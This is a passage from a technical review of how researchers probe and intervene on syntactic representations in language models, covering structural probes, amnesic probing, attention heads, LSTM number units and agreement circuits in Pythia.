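Unlike BERT, GPT-style models have only an unfinished tree to work with at each point in a sentence. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 handles this, using sentences with ambiguous openings such as "Even though the band left the party". If *the party* is what the band left, a new subject has to follow, as in "we stayed". If the band simply left, *the party* is the subject of the next clause, as in "the party went on".

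They first applied an ordinary structural probe. Before the model read *went*, the probe connected *party* to *left*. When *went* appeared, the vectors at *left* and *party* did not change, but the vector at *went* was closer to *party* than the vector at *left* was. The minimum spanning tree therefore dropped the edge between *left* and *party* and connected *party* to *went*. So a left-to-right model can change the recovered tree without changing any earlier vector.

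But a spanning tree connects every word, so it cannot show that a word has no head yet. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to imitate a parser that builds the tree step by step. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, each represented by its top word. At each step it either joins the two most recent partial trees, with an edge in either direction, or moves on to the next word. After *party*, the two most recent words on the stack are *left* and *party*. If the parser joins them, *party* becomes the object of *left*, but if it moves on, *party* can still become a subject.

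One of their probes takes this decision from the structural probe's geometry:

P(move on) = σ((d − τ) / β)

where d is the probe's distance between the two words, τ is a threshold, β controls how sharp the threshold is, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The further apart the words are, the less likely the probe is to join them. If it does join them, the predicted depths determine the direction of the edge. Another probe replaces this formula with a small neural network that receives the two vectors. A third has no explicit stack, and uses an attention mechanism over all the words so far.

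The researchers then used gradient ascent to edit GPT-2's vectors before it produced the next word, making one decision or the other more probable. Edits through the network-based probe had the predicted effect in both the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. Editing towards "the band simply left" made continuations such as "went on" more likely, and editing towards the other reading did the reverse. Edits through the geometric probe and the probe without a stack did not have the predicted effects.

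The largest effect was at layer 2 of the small model, where Eisape and colleagues report that the matching continuations became about eight times as likely on average. They give this increase as 3 nats, but 3 nats is a factor of about 20 and 3 bits is a factor of 8, so they may have meant bits. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms, which is possible even with an eightfold increase if the continuations were very unlikely to begin with.

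The control continuations weaken the result somewhat. One kind fitted both readings, as in "that was raging", and another fitted neither. Edits through the network-based probe did not have the predicted effects on these controls, so the edits may have changed more than the parsing decision.

The failure of the geometric edits matters more for the structural probe. The probes used for editing had a dropout rate of 0.4, so redundant copies are a less likely reason for the failure. An edit through the distance formula moves the vectors mainly along the directions that B stretches most, while a network-based probe can use other directions. The success of the network-based probe is therefore evidence that GPT-2 uses something related to that probe's parsing decisions, but not that GPT-2 uses the distances a structural probe measures. In these experiments, the only positive evidence that a model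 uses those distances comes from BERT.

### Removing a property

Researchers can also remove syntactic information from a model's vectors altogether, rather than replace one tree with another. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this idea. If a model needs a property to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that property is removed.

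They used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then removes the direction that the classifier relies on. For a direction w of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

If the classifier's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8) and a word has the vector (5, 5), their dot product is 7. Subtracting 7w gives the new vector (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is zero, as it will be for every other word, so the classifier can no longer use w to distinguish the labels. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so INLP trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a classifier can do no better than always choosing the most common label. For a property with 41 labels, each round removes 41 directions.

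Removing directions from a model's representations can lower its performance whatever those directions encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. Removing the directions that encode a property is evidence that the model uses the property only if performance drops more than it does in the control.

"Amnesic Probing" tested six properties in BERT-base, including parts of speech, phrase boundaries, and dependency labels such as "subject" and "object". These labels are only part of the tree, since knowing that a word is an object doesn't tell us which verb it belongs to. Each test was run with the target word visible and with it masked. With the word visible, BERT had little to predict and was correct 94% of the time. Accuracy fell to 7.1% when information about dependency labels was removed from BERT's representations, and to 12.3% in a control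 that removed the same number of random directions.

When the word was masked, which is the more natural test, removing the dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. The random control also gave 4.7%, so this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to predict masked words. Removing broad parts of speech had a clearer effect, since accuracy was 33.3% after removal and 54.6% in the control. Removing phrase boundaries hardly mattered, although a probe could identify them with about 85% accuracy. When the words were visible, probe accuracy across the six properties had almost no correlation with how much removing each property hurt BERT's performance.

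The dependency result is uninformative because INLP removed too much. Over 20 rounds, it removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, so many of the directions must have overlapped. Elazar and colleagues tried to restore the model's accuracy by giving it the correct label for each word and retraining its final layer. Accuracy on masked words rose only to 20.5%, so INLP must have removed information besides the labels.

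*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average vector of all other words. LEACE removes just as few directions and is proven to eliminate all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy on masked words after the removal of dependency labels, compared with 57.0% before removal.

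| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without label directions (%) | Accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 738 | 17.0 | 9.2 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| LEACE | 41 | 48.2 | 56.5 |

In the repeated INLP experiment, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones. With the newer methods, removing random directions made almost no difference, while removing the label directions caused a drop of 9 to 12 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels support word prediction.

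The evidence is better than INLP's, but the random control is still not a fair match. It removes the same number of directions but less of each vector. The new vectors had an average cosine similarity with the originals of 0.97 after the random version of mean projection and 0.81 after the targeted version. The figures for LEACE were 0.97 and 0.89. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the larger change to the vectors. A better control would remove random directions until the vectors had changed by the same amount.

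Dependency labels also overlap with parts of speech, so removing one will partly remove the other. The label for an article, for example, almost identifies the word as an article. Restoring the correct labels doesn't settle whether the labels or the parts of speech mattered. Doing so after mean projection raised accuracy to 64.7%, well above the original 57.0%, because the label of a missing word is a strong hint about what the word is.

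### Comparing 32 models

If a model's grammatical behaviour depends on the tree that a probe recovers, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama and RoBERTa.

They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena. In one pair, the correct sentence is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", and the incorrect one ends in *donates*. For each model, the researchers trained structural probes on the Penn Treebank, chose the layer with the best score, and measured UUAS on BLiMP's correct sentences. They then fitted a straight line through the 32 results:

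BLiMP accuracy = constant + slope × UUAS

The slope was 0.133, meaning an extra 10 points of UUAS was associated with about 1.3 extra points of accuracy. The slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and the adjusted R² was 0.049, so probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Scores from Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version of the probe predicted accuracy no better. A third probe, which predicts each word's head, had a slope of zero.

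Among the 13 phenomena, the relationship was significant only for anaphor agreement, the requirement that a word like *herself* match the noun it refers to. The adjusted R² was 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal probe. For subject–verb agreement, where the tree should matter at least as much, the slope was slightly negative and not significant.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the exception is spurious, partly because of a control probe. This probe predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word. It should therefore reflect the general quality of a model's vectors, not syntax. Yet its scores predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.299, so such a correlation can evidently arise without syntax.

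That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the exception. The control probe's scores did not predict anaphor agreement at all, and adding them to the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope (from 0.165 to 0.168), which remained significant. A better reason for doubt is that all the models scored between 93% and 100% on anaphor agreement, so the regression line is fitted to very small differences.

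The researchers also examined models individually. For four difficult sets of pairs, they identified the tree edge that seems most relevant, such as *guests*–*donate* in the example, and checked whether the probe recovered it in the sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Correct choices generally did not go with better trees either. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the sentences they judged correctly.

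A mismatch rate of 40% to 60% is about what we would expect if the two outcomes were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the edge 60% of the time and the model is right 70% of the time, the outcomes will differ in 46% of cases by chance (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). The mismatch rate is stronger evidence against a link than the regression across models, because it compares the probe's errors with the errors of the same model.

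The agreement comparison, though, is flawed for the 21 GPT-style models. They predict *donate* from the vector at *waiter*, before computing any vector for *donate*. The probe measures the distance between *guests* and *donate* afterwards, so the distance cannot have influenced the choice of verb. A fairer test would look for the subject in the vectors that exist before the verb, as Eisape and colleagues did with their unfinished trees.

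Agarwal and colleagues argue that the question of whether probe scores predict behaviour comes before the question of whether the probed representations cause it. Their negative result still leaves the causal question open, because a factor can be essential in every case without explaining the differences between cases. No petrol car runs without fuel, but the amount in its tank doesn't predict its top speed. All 32 models could use the same kind of subspace to find subjects, while their UUAS varied because of adverbial clauses and other edges that rarely affect agreement. Their accuracy could vary for reasons unrelated to trees, such as how well they handle rare words.

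The regression also does not rule out a fairly strong relationship. An adjusted R² of 0.049 across 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent and many belong to the same families. Overall accuracy also ranges only from about 78% to 86%, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

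The study shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar directly, and Agarwal and colleagues are right to recommend tests such as BLiMP instead. But only an intervention on a particular model can show whether it uses a particular subspace. Besides gradient edits and removal, researchers can copy activations from one sentence of a minimal pair into the other, or train a subspace from the start to have the intended effect on the output.

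## Attention heads and neurons as smaller units of analysis

Even when a model uses the tree that a structural probe recovers, the probe doesn't show which parts of the network produced the tree. A trained probe identifies a subspace, and most subspaces don't correspond to any particular neuron or attention head.

### Why a structural probe names no neuron

One might hope to find the responsible neurons by inspecting the rows of B, but training doesn't fix those rows. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. QᵀQ is then the identity matrix, so

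‖QB(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀQᵀQB(hᵢ − hⱼ) = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

If B is a structural probe's matrix and Q is an orthogonal matrix, B and QB give the same distances, loss and trees, although their rows can look entirely different. The distances determine only BᵀB. The rows of B and QB also span the same space, which Chi and colleagues call the syntactic subspace.

Suppose word vectors have only two coordinates, and B has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Rotating the output by about 37 degrees gives QB, with the rows (0.48, 0.64) and (0.36, 0.48). If two words differ by x in the first coordinate and y in the second, both matrices give the squared distance

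d² = (0.6x + 0.8y)² = 0.36x² + 0.96xy + 0.64y²

Although BᵀB refers to the model's own coordinates, its weights of 0.36 and 0.64 are not a sound way to rank them, because the middle term depends on both coordinates. A difference of (4, −3), for example, is large in both coordinates but gives a distance of zero. The weights also depend on scale. If the model stored the second coordinate at a tenth of its size, the probe would need a weight 100 times larger for that coordinate to produce the same distances.

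The probe would single out one coordinate if B had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), but the loss does not favour this solution. For a real model, B generally spreads its weight over all the coordinates. Limisiewicz and Mareček removed the arbitrary rotation from their version of the probe, which gives it definite axes, but each axis can still mix every coordinate.

Even if information about a syntax tree were confined to a single coordinate of a transformer's hidden state, researchers could not tell from that coordinate which component produced it, because every attention head and feed-forward neuron in the layers below can add to it. To find out what computes the tree, they have to examine the heads and neurons themselves.

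### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

An attention head computes its weights from two vectors for each word, a query q and a key k, which it obtains by multiplying the word's vector by two learned matrices:

weight from word i to word j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / sum over words l of exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

Researchers can read these weights without training a probe. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this for all 144 attention heads of BERT-base. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the attention head's prediction. In an attention head for subjects, for example, the largest weight from *keys* should go to *rust*.

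They scored the guesses on the Penn Treebank, one grammatical relation at a time. For each relation, the baseline always guesses the word at the fixed offset that works best, such as the next word or the one two places back. In the table, "8-11" means attention head 11 in layer 8.

| Relation | Example | Best attention head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article to noun | *the* → *cabinet* | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
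| Direct object to verb | *cat* → *chased* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | *was* → *stolen* | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition to its object | *to* → *cabinet* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifier to noun | *car* → *keys* | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to verb | *keys* → *rust* | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |

Some attention heads match a grammatical relation far better than the baseline, though BERT was trained without grammatical labels. But the best attention head for subjects, the relation that matters most for agreement, is only 13 points above the baseline. No single attention head covers syntax as a whole, and the best one overall finds 34.5% of all grammatical heads, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

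These accuracies count only words that have the relation in question. The score for attention head 8-10 shows that the head usually connects an object to its verb, but not that it distinguishes objects from other nouns. An attention head that connected every noun to the nearest verb on its left would also do well on English objects, and the fixed-offset baseline doesn't rule out that head 8-10 does this.

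Clark and colleagues show that attention head 8-10 in BERT responds selectively to nouns. In this head, other words attend mostly to a marker that separates the two texts in BERT's input. This marker receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, but from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to it have almost no effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that the marker serves as a default target when a head's function doesn't apply.

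To measure how much syntax the attention heads contain together, they trained a probe that adds up the weights from all 144, in both directions:

score for i as the head of j = sum over attention heads k of (wₖ × weight from i to j + uₖ × weight from j to i)

This probe, which has only 288 trained parameters, found the correct grammatical head for 61% of words. A small network that received fixed GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, did almost as well at 58%. Letting the probe's parameters depend on the two words' GloVe vectors raised its score to 77%. The same probe scored only 30% on a BERT with random attention weights, so the trained attention contributes a great deal.

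Clark and colleagues note that their attention probe's 77% is close to the structural probe's 80% UUAS, and suggest that BERT's vectors contain little syntactic information beyond what its attention contains. The scores are not comparable enough to support this, because UUAS ignores the direction of edges, the structural probe reads a single layer, and the attention probe also gets information about the words from GloVe.

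All of this evidence is observational. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work that found attention weights could often be changed substantially without affecting a model's predictions. They answer that they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and that a head that has learned a relation is interesting even if the model doesn't always use it.

### Removing attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested whether such attention heads matter to a model's output. They studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. The encoder, which processes the English sentence, has 48 attention heads.

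Voita and colleagues called an attention head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than that of a baseline that always picks the most common relative position. In the English–Russian model trained on news and similar text, one head connected verbs to their objects with 78% accuracy, compared with 41% for the baseline. The best head for connecting verbs to their subjects reached 45% in that model and 77% in a model trained on film subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles contain more sentences with *I* and *you*, so the model needs the subject more often to choose the right Russian verb ending. The subtitle model also had more than twice as much training data and much shorter sentences, either of which could explain the difference.

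To remove attention heads, they multiplied the output of each one by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

Increasing λ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder, which produces the translation, fixed during this training so that it could not take over the encoder's functions. In the English–Russian model for news and similar text, they removed 38 of the 48 attention heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. In the subtitle model, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

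After Voita and colleagues had pruned all but 17 attention heads, those left still performed every role the team had identified: attending to a neighbouring word, to the rarest word in the sentence, or to a word in a particular grammatical relation. Pruning removed the specialised heads last, which is better evidence of their importance than their accuracy on a treebank.

The remaining attention heads may have changed during pruning, however, because the rest of the encoder continued to train. With few attention heads left, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows which roles a small encoder needs, but not exactly what each attention head contributed to the original model. BLEU also measures overall translation quality, so it doesn't show whether removing an attention head that tracks subjects causes agreement errors.

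*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found similar redundancy in a simplified mathematical model. If the model has H heads and must detect F hidden features, about H − F heads can be removed with little loss.

### Number units in an LSTM

The most detailed early account of agreement came from studying single neurons. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues examined the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained only to predict the next word. The model has 1,300 hidden units in two layers. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and tested the model's subject-verb agreement on generated sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy".

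Removing either unit 776 or unit 988 reduced accuracy to about chance on hard sentences. In the table, "small" means a loss of less than 10 percentage points.

| Subject | Noun in between | Intact model (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | small | small |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | small | 54.2 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | small |
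| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | small |

Unit 776 is needed for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. On the natural sentences Linzen and colleagues collected, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

The equations of an LSTM show how one unit can retain the subject's number. Each unit updates its stored value C at every word:

new C = f × old C + i × candidate

The forget gate f controls how much of the old value the unit keeps, and the input gate i controls how much of the new candidate it adds. In an idealised example, the plural unit has f = 0, i = 1 and a candidate of 0.9 at *keys*, so it stores 0.9. During *to the cabinet*, f = 1 and i = 0, so *cabinet* doesn't change the stored value. A third gate then releases the value when the model predicts the verb. Both units behaved much like this. The main difference was that the input gate stayed slightly open for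 one word after the subject, perhaps because the next word may also be a noun, as in "the key cabinets".

To find what controls these gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict, from all the hidden units, how many phrases were still open at each word. This is close to a depth probe, and it explained 85% of the variation. One of the units with the largest weights, unit 1150, became more active between the subject and its verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when another clause separated the two.

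Unit 1150's connections to the number units fit this pattern. Its weights to their forget gates were strongly positive, 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates were strongly negative, 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units toward keeping their stored value and blocking input from new nouns.

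The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units, because removing it alone did not have a comparable effect. Removing the whole group of syntax units did reduce accuracy on sentences with a second noun, usually by significantly more than removing random groups of the same size. This result doesn't show what unit 1150 contributes by itself, so the evidence for its role comes from its activity and its connections.

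The LSTM also has a simpler way to handle agreement, using ten other units that store the number of the most recent noun. Removing them lowered accuracy on easy sentences. When the model made a mistake, the two long-distance units still usually had the right number, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-distance units may have outweighed them. An ordinary probe could decode number from either group, but only the intervention shows which group the model depends on for which sentences.

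Transformers may not store grammatical number in single units as LSTMs can. Each LSTM unit has its own gates, which can protect a value stored in that unit. A transformer uses attention to carry the subject's number to the verb's position, so storing it in one coordinate has no comparable advantage.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

Zeroing one neuron at a time is slow in a large network and can miss information shared among many neurons. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) instead used a probe to find candidate neurons. They trained a linear classifier to predict labels such as part of speech from the activations of LSTM translation systems and language models, then ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their classifier weights.

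The classifier's loss has two penalties on the weights. One pushes small weights to zero, so that a few important neurons stand out. The other stops the classifier from keeping only one neuron out of a correlated group. To rank neurons for all labels together, the procedure first selects, for each label, the highest-weighted neurons that together account for a small share of the total weight. It then gradually raises the share and adds the newly selected neurons to the list.

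To test the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom tenth of the neurons. They did this first with the trained classifier and then after retraining it on the neurons they kept. These are the results for English parts of speech in a translation system:

| Neurons kept | Original classifier (%) | Retrained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

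The information looks highly concentrated in the first column mostly because the original classifier had put its weight on the top neurons. After retraining, even the bottom tenth of neurons supported 80.6% accuracy. As a baseline, giving each word its most common tag is right 91.6% of the time, so most of what the classifier needs may be the word's identity rather than its role in the sentence.

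The number of neurons involved depended on the label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, while question adverbs such as *where* needed fewer than ten. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found a similar contrast in transformers, where interjections involved a few neurons and verbs involved many.

### Neurons with several meanings

To interpret single neurons, Dalvi and colleagues listed the words that activated each one most strongly. The top ten for a "month" neuron included *August*, *July* and *January*, but also *presidential*. The list for a "negation" neuron included *not*, *nor* and *neither*, but also *appeal*. *Presidential* and *appeal* could be harmless exceptions, or the neurons could have other functions that the labels miss.

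Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this to models having to represent more features than they have neurons. Suppose a model represents "plural subject" by adding (0.6, 0.8) to a vector of two neurons' activations, and "the text is about politics" by adding (0.8, −0.6). The two directions are perpendicular, so a linear probe can read either one without interference. But the first neuron's activation rises by 0.6 for a plural subject and by 0.8 for a political text. Someone who examined only its strongest activations might label it "politics", and setting it to zero would damage both features. A third feature would have to overlap with at least one of the other two, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

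Polysemanticity is closely related to the reason a structural probe does not identify individual neurons. If a model represents syntax along directions that mix coordinates, each coordinate will also help represent other things. Sparse autoencoders address this problem by replacing neurons with a larger set of learned features.

### Encoded in a neuron, used by the model

Even a neuron with a single clear meaning may not affect the model's output. Dalvi and colleagues found some evidence of this by removing neurons from a translation system. Translation quality fell less when they removed the neurons that ranked highest for grammatical labels than when they removed neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in an independently trained system. But overall translation quality is a crude measure of whether a model uses grammar.

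Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings on multilingual BERT, covering 13 properties such as number, gender and tense in nine languages. One was the linear ranking of Dalvi and colleagues. Another chose neurons greedily, by how much each added to the accuracy of a probe that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of activations. The third did not use a probe at all:

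score of a neuron = sum over pairs of labels of |average activation for one label − average activation for the other|

If a neuron averages 0.9 for plural words and 0.1 for singular ones, its score for grammatical number is 0.8. By this score, the top 100 neurons for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the same probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of them, one probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with the neurons it ranked highest.

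They then changed the values of the top-ranked neurons and measured how the model's word predictions changed with respect to the property. The ranking made without a probe was not the best for probing, but it selected neurons that the model used more than those selected by the other two rankings. The neurons that encoded the property only partly overlapped with those the model used.

Duplicate information, which Tucker and colleagues found in whole vectors, could explain this result. If ten neurons encode that a word is plural, a probe may rely on only one or two of them. The difference in averages ranks all ten highly, so intervening on the top-ranked neurons is more likely to include the ones that later layers use.

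### Was this a precursor of mechanistic interpretability?

Research on attention heads and neurons developed in parallel with the structural probe in natural language processing (NLP). The dates don't support treating the probe as an early step that led from whole vectors to heads, neurons and eventually circuits. Dalvi and colleagues' paper appeared in December 2018, and it cites neuron studies from 2016, on how translation systems track sentence length, and a well-known 2017 study of a neuron for sentiment. The work on number units followed in March 2019 and the two studies of attention heads in May and June, the same year as the structural probe. Manning co-wrote both the structural probe paper and the BERT attention study.

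Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in March 2020, in a series of OpenAI articles on neurons and circuits in vision models. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image's classification. Some of the OpenAI researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. In NLP, Lakretz and colleagues had already described their aim as a "mechanistic understanding" and their result as a "neural circuit" a year before Olah's article.

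Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". The answers in the table apply their definitions to three of the 2019 studies.

| Definition | Structural probe | BERT attention heads | LSTM number units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the model | no | no | yes |
| Broad technical: describes the model's activations or weights | yes | yes | yes |
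| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | no | no | no |
| Broad cultural: any research on AI interpretability | yes | yes | yes |

The broad meanings are common. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) lists the BERT attention study as mechanistic interpretability, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that many researchers now classify probing the same way. Some researchers prefer an even narrower technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most early work presented as mechanistic, and probably the number units too, since the study doesn't explain how the network recognises the subject.

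Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that for language models, unlike vision models, the goals and methods of mechanistic interpretability directly continued existing research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarise the opposing view, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly concede this, saying that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work, which had described attention heads one at a time, because it explained how pairs interact. Given the sequence "ABABA", an induction head helps the model predict "B" by finding an earlier "A" and the token that followed it. To do this, it needs information from another attention head.

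Explaining a behaviour through interacting components is an advance on listing attention heads and the relations they match. The LSTM study had already taken this approach in 2019, when it traced connections between units. Circuit research added a sustained programme of this work in transformers, where attention heads in different layers pass information through a shared vector.

Some methods passed from one field to the other. Mechanistic researchers adopted linear probes, along with the objection that probes provide no evidence about causes. The origins of other methods were sometimes overlooked. A popular guide to the field credits activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2023, Belinkov publicly criticised a paper on controlling models through their representations for ignoring about five years of related work. But *In-context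 Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) does cite both of the 2019 studies of attention heads.

The circuit approach arose separately, in research on vision models, and the community around it came largely from outside NLP. Many of its members wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that NLP researchers rarely read.

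## Circuits for subject–verb agreement

To choose *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", a GPT-style model has to carry the information that *keys* is plural to *cabinet*, where it predicts the next word. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, traces most of this process in a billion-parameter model to one attention head and 18 neurons. Like edits guided by a structural probe, their method changes activations inside the model, but it doesn't need a treebank.

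### Activation patching

Chen and Chin used activation patching to change the distances between word vectors, but the method can also show which components affect a model's prediction. It works best with a minimal pair such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and store the output of every component at every position.
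2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers *is* to *are*.
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace the output of one component at one position with the stored output from the first.
4. Measure how far the preference has moved towards *are*.

The later layers process the patched vector as usual. If the preference changes, the component must carry information that depends on the subject's number, because nothing else differs between the sentences. Patching requires a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first and patch only the components with the largest estimates.

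Yao and colleagues measure the preference as an agreement gap, averaged over many pairs:

G = log p(*is*) − log p(*are*)

A gap of 3 means that *is* is about 20 times as likely as *are*. Write G_b for the gap on the original sentence and G_s for the gap on its partner, where a good model has a negative gap. Two scores then describe a component, or a set of components:

necessity = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

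sufficiency = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s)

G_avg is the gap after the experimenter replaces the component's activation with its average over many sentences. If the preference disappears, necessity is 100%. G_swap is the gap after the experimenter patches in the activation from the partner sentence. If this has the same effect as changing the subject, sufficiency is 100%.

Suppose the normal gaps are 3 and −3. The table gives invented results for two attention heads.

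| Attention head | G_avg | Necessity | G_swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the subject's number | 1.0 | 67% | −1.5 | 75% |
| Helps to locate the subject | 1.2 | 60% | 3.0 | 0% |

The second head matters to agreement, but its output is the same for *key* and *keys*, so swapping that output has no effect. A high sufficiency score shows that a component can control the choice of verb while the rest of the model keeps running, not that it could produce agreement by itself.

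### The circuit changes after the behaviour settles

Yao and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8 attention heads each, and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds. The test sentences came in pairs and followed a template, as in "The guard near the doctors". A model scored a point only if it chose the right verb for both sentences in a pair.

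After 512 training steps, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and pythia-1b scored 99.0%. By the end of training at step 143,000, these figures had fallen slightly to 91.7% and 94.8%. All of pythia-1b's errors at that point were in sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject.

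To see whether the mechanism was equally stable, the researchers ranked the feed-forward neurons at the subject's position with relevance patching, or RelP. This method multiplies a neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the agreement gap depends on it. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons it took for necessity and sufficiency both to reach 50%. They also scored every attention head at the position where the model predicts the verb, by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. These are the results for pythia-1b:

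| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 (%) | Layer 13, head 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 67.1 |

The model kept choosing the right verb while the number of neurons in the circuit fell sharply and a different head became the leading one. Eight of the ten smaller models showed a similar drop, from between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The leading head changed in six of the ten.

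The other two smaller models had spikes in their training loss. After its spike, one of them needed 255 neurons instead of 35, and only one of the original 35 was still in the set. The model also lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it.

A test such as BLiMP would not detect most of this reorganisation, because accuracy hardly changes. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for the later one, but they have not tested this. The neuron counts are approximate, since the researchers tried only powers of two and interpolated between them. The trend also depends somewhat on the threshold. With 70% instead of 50%, the count for pythia-1b rises again at the end of training, probably because neurons at the verb-predicting position contribute more by then.

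### From *keys* to *are* in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues built a small circuit by hand for the final checkpoint of pythia-1b. They started with 21 neurons, chosen mostly from the RelP ranking, and removed three that made little difference. They don't claim that the circuit is complete or as small as possible.

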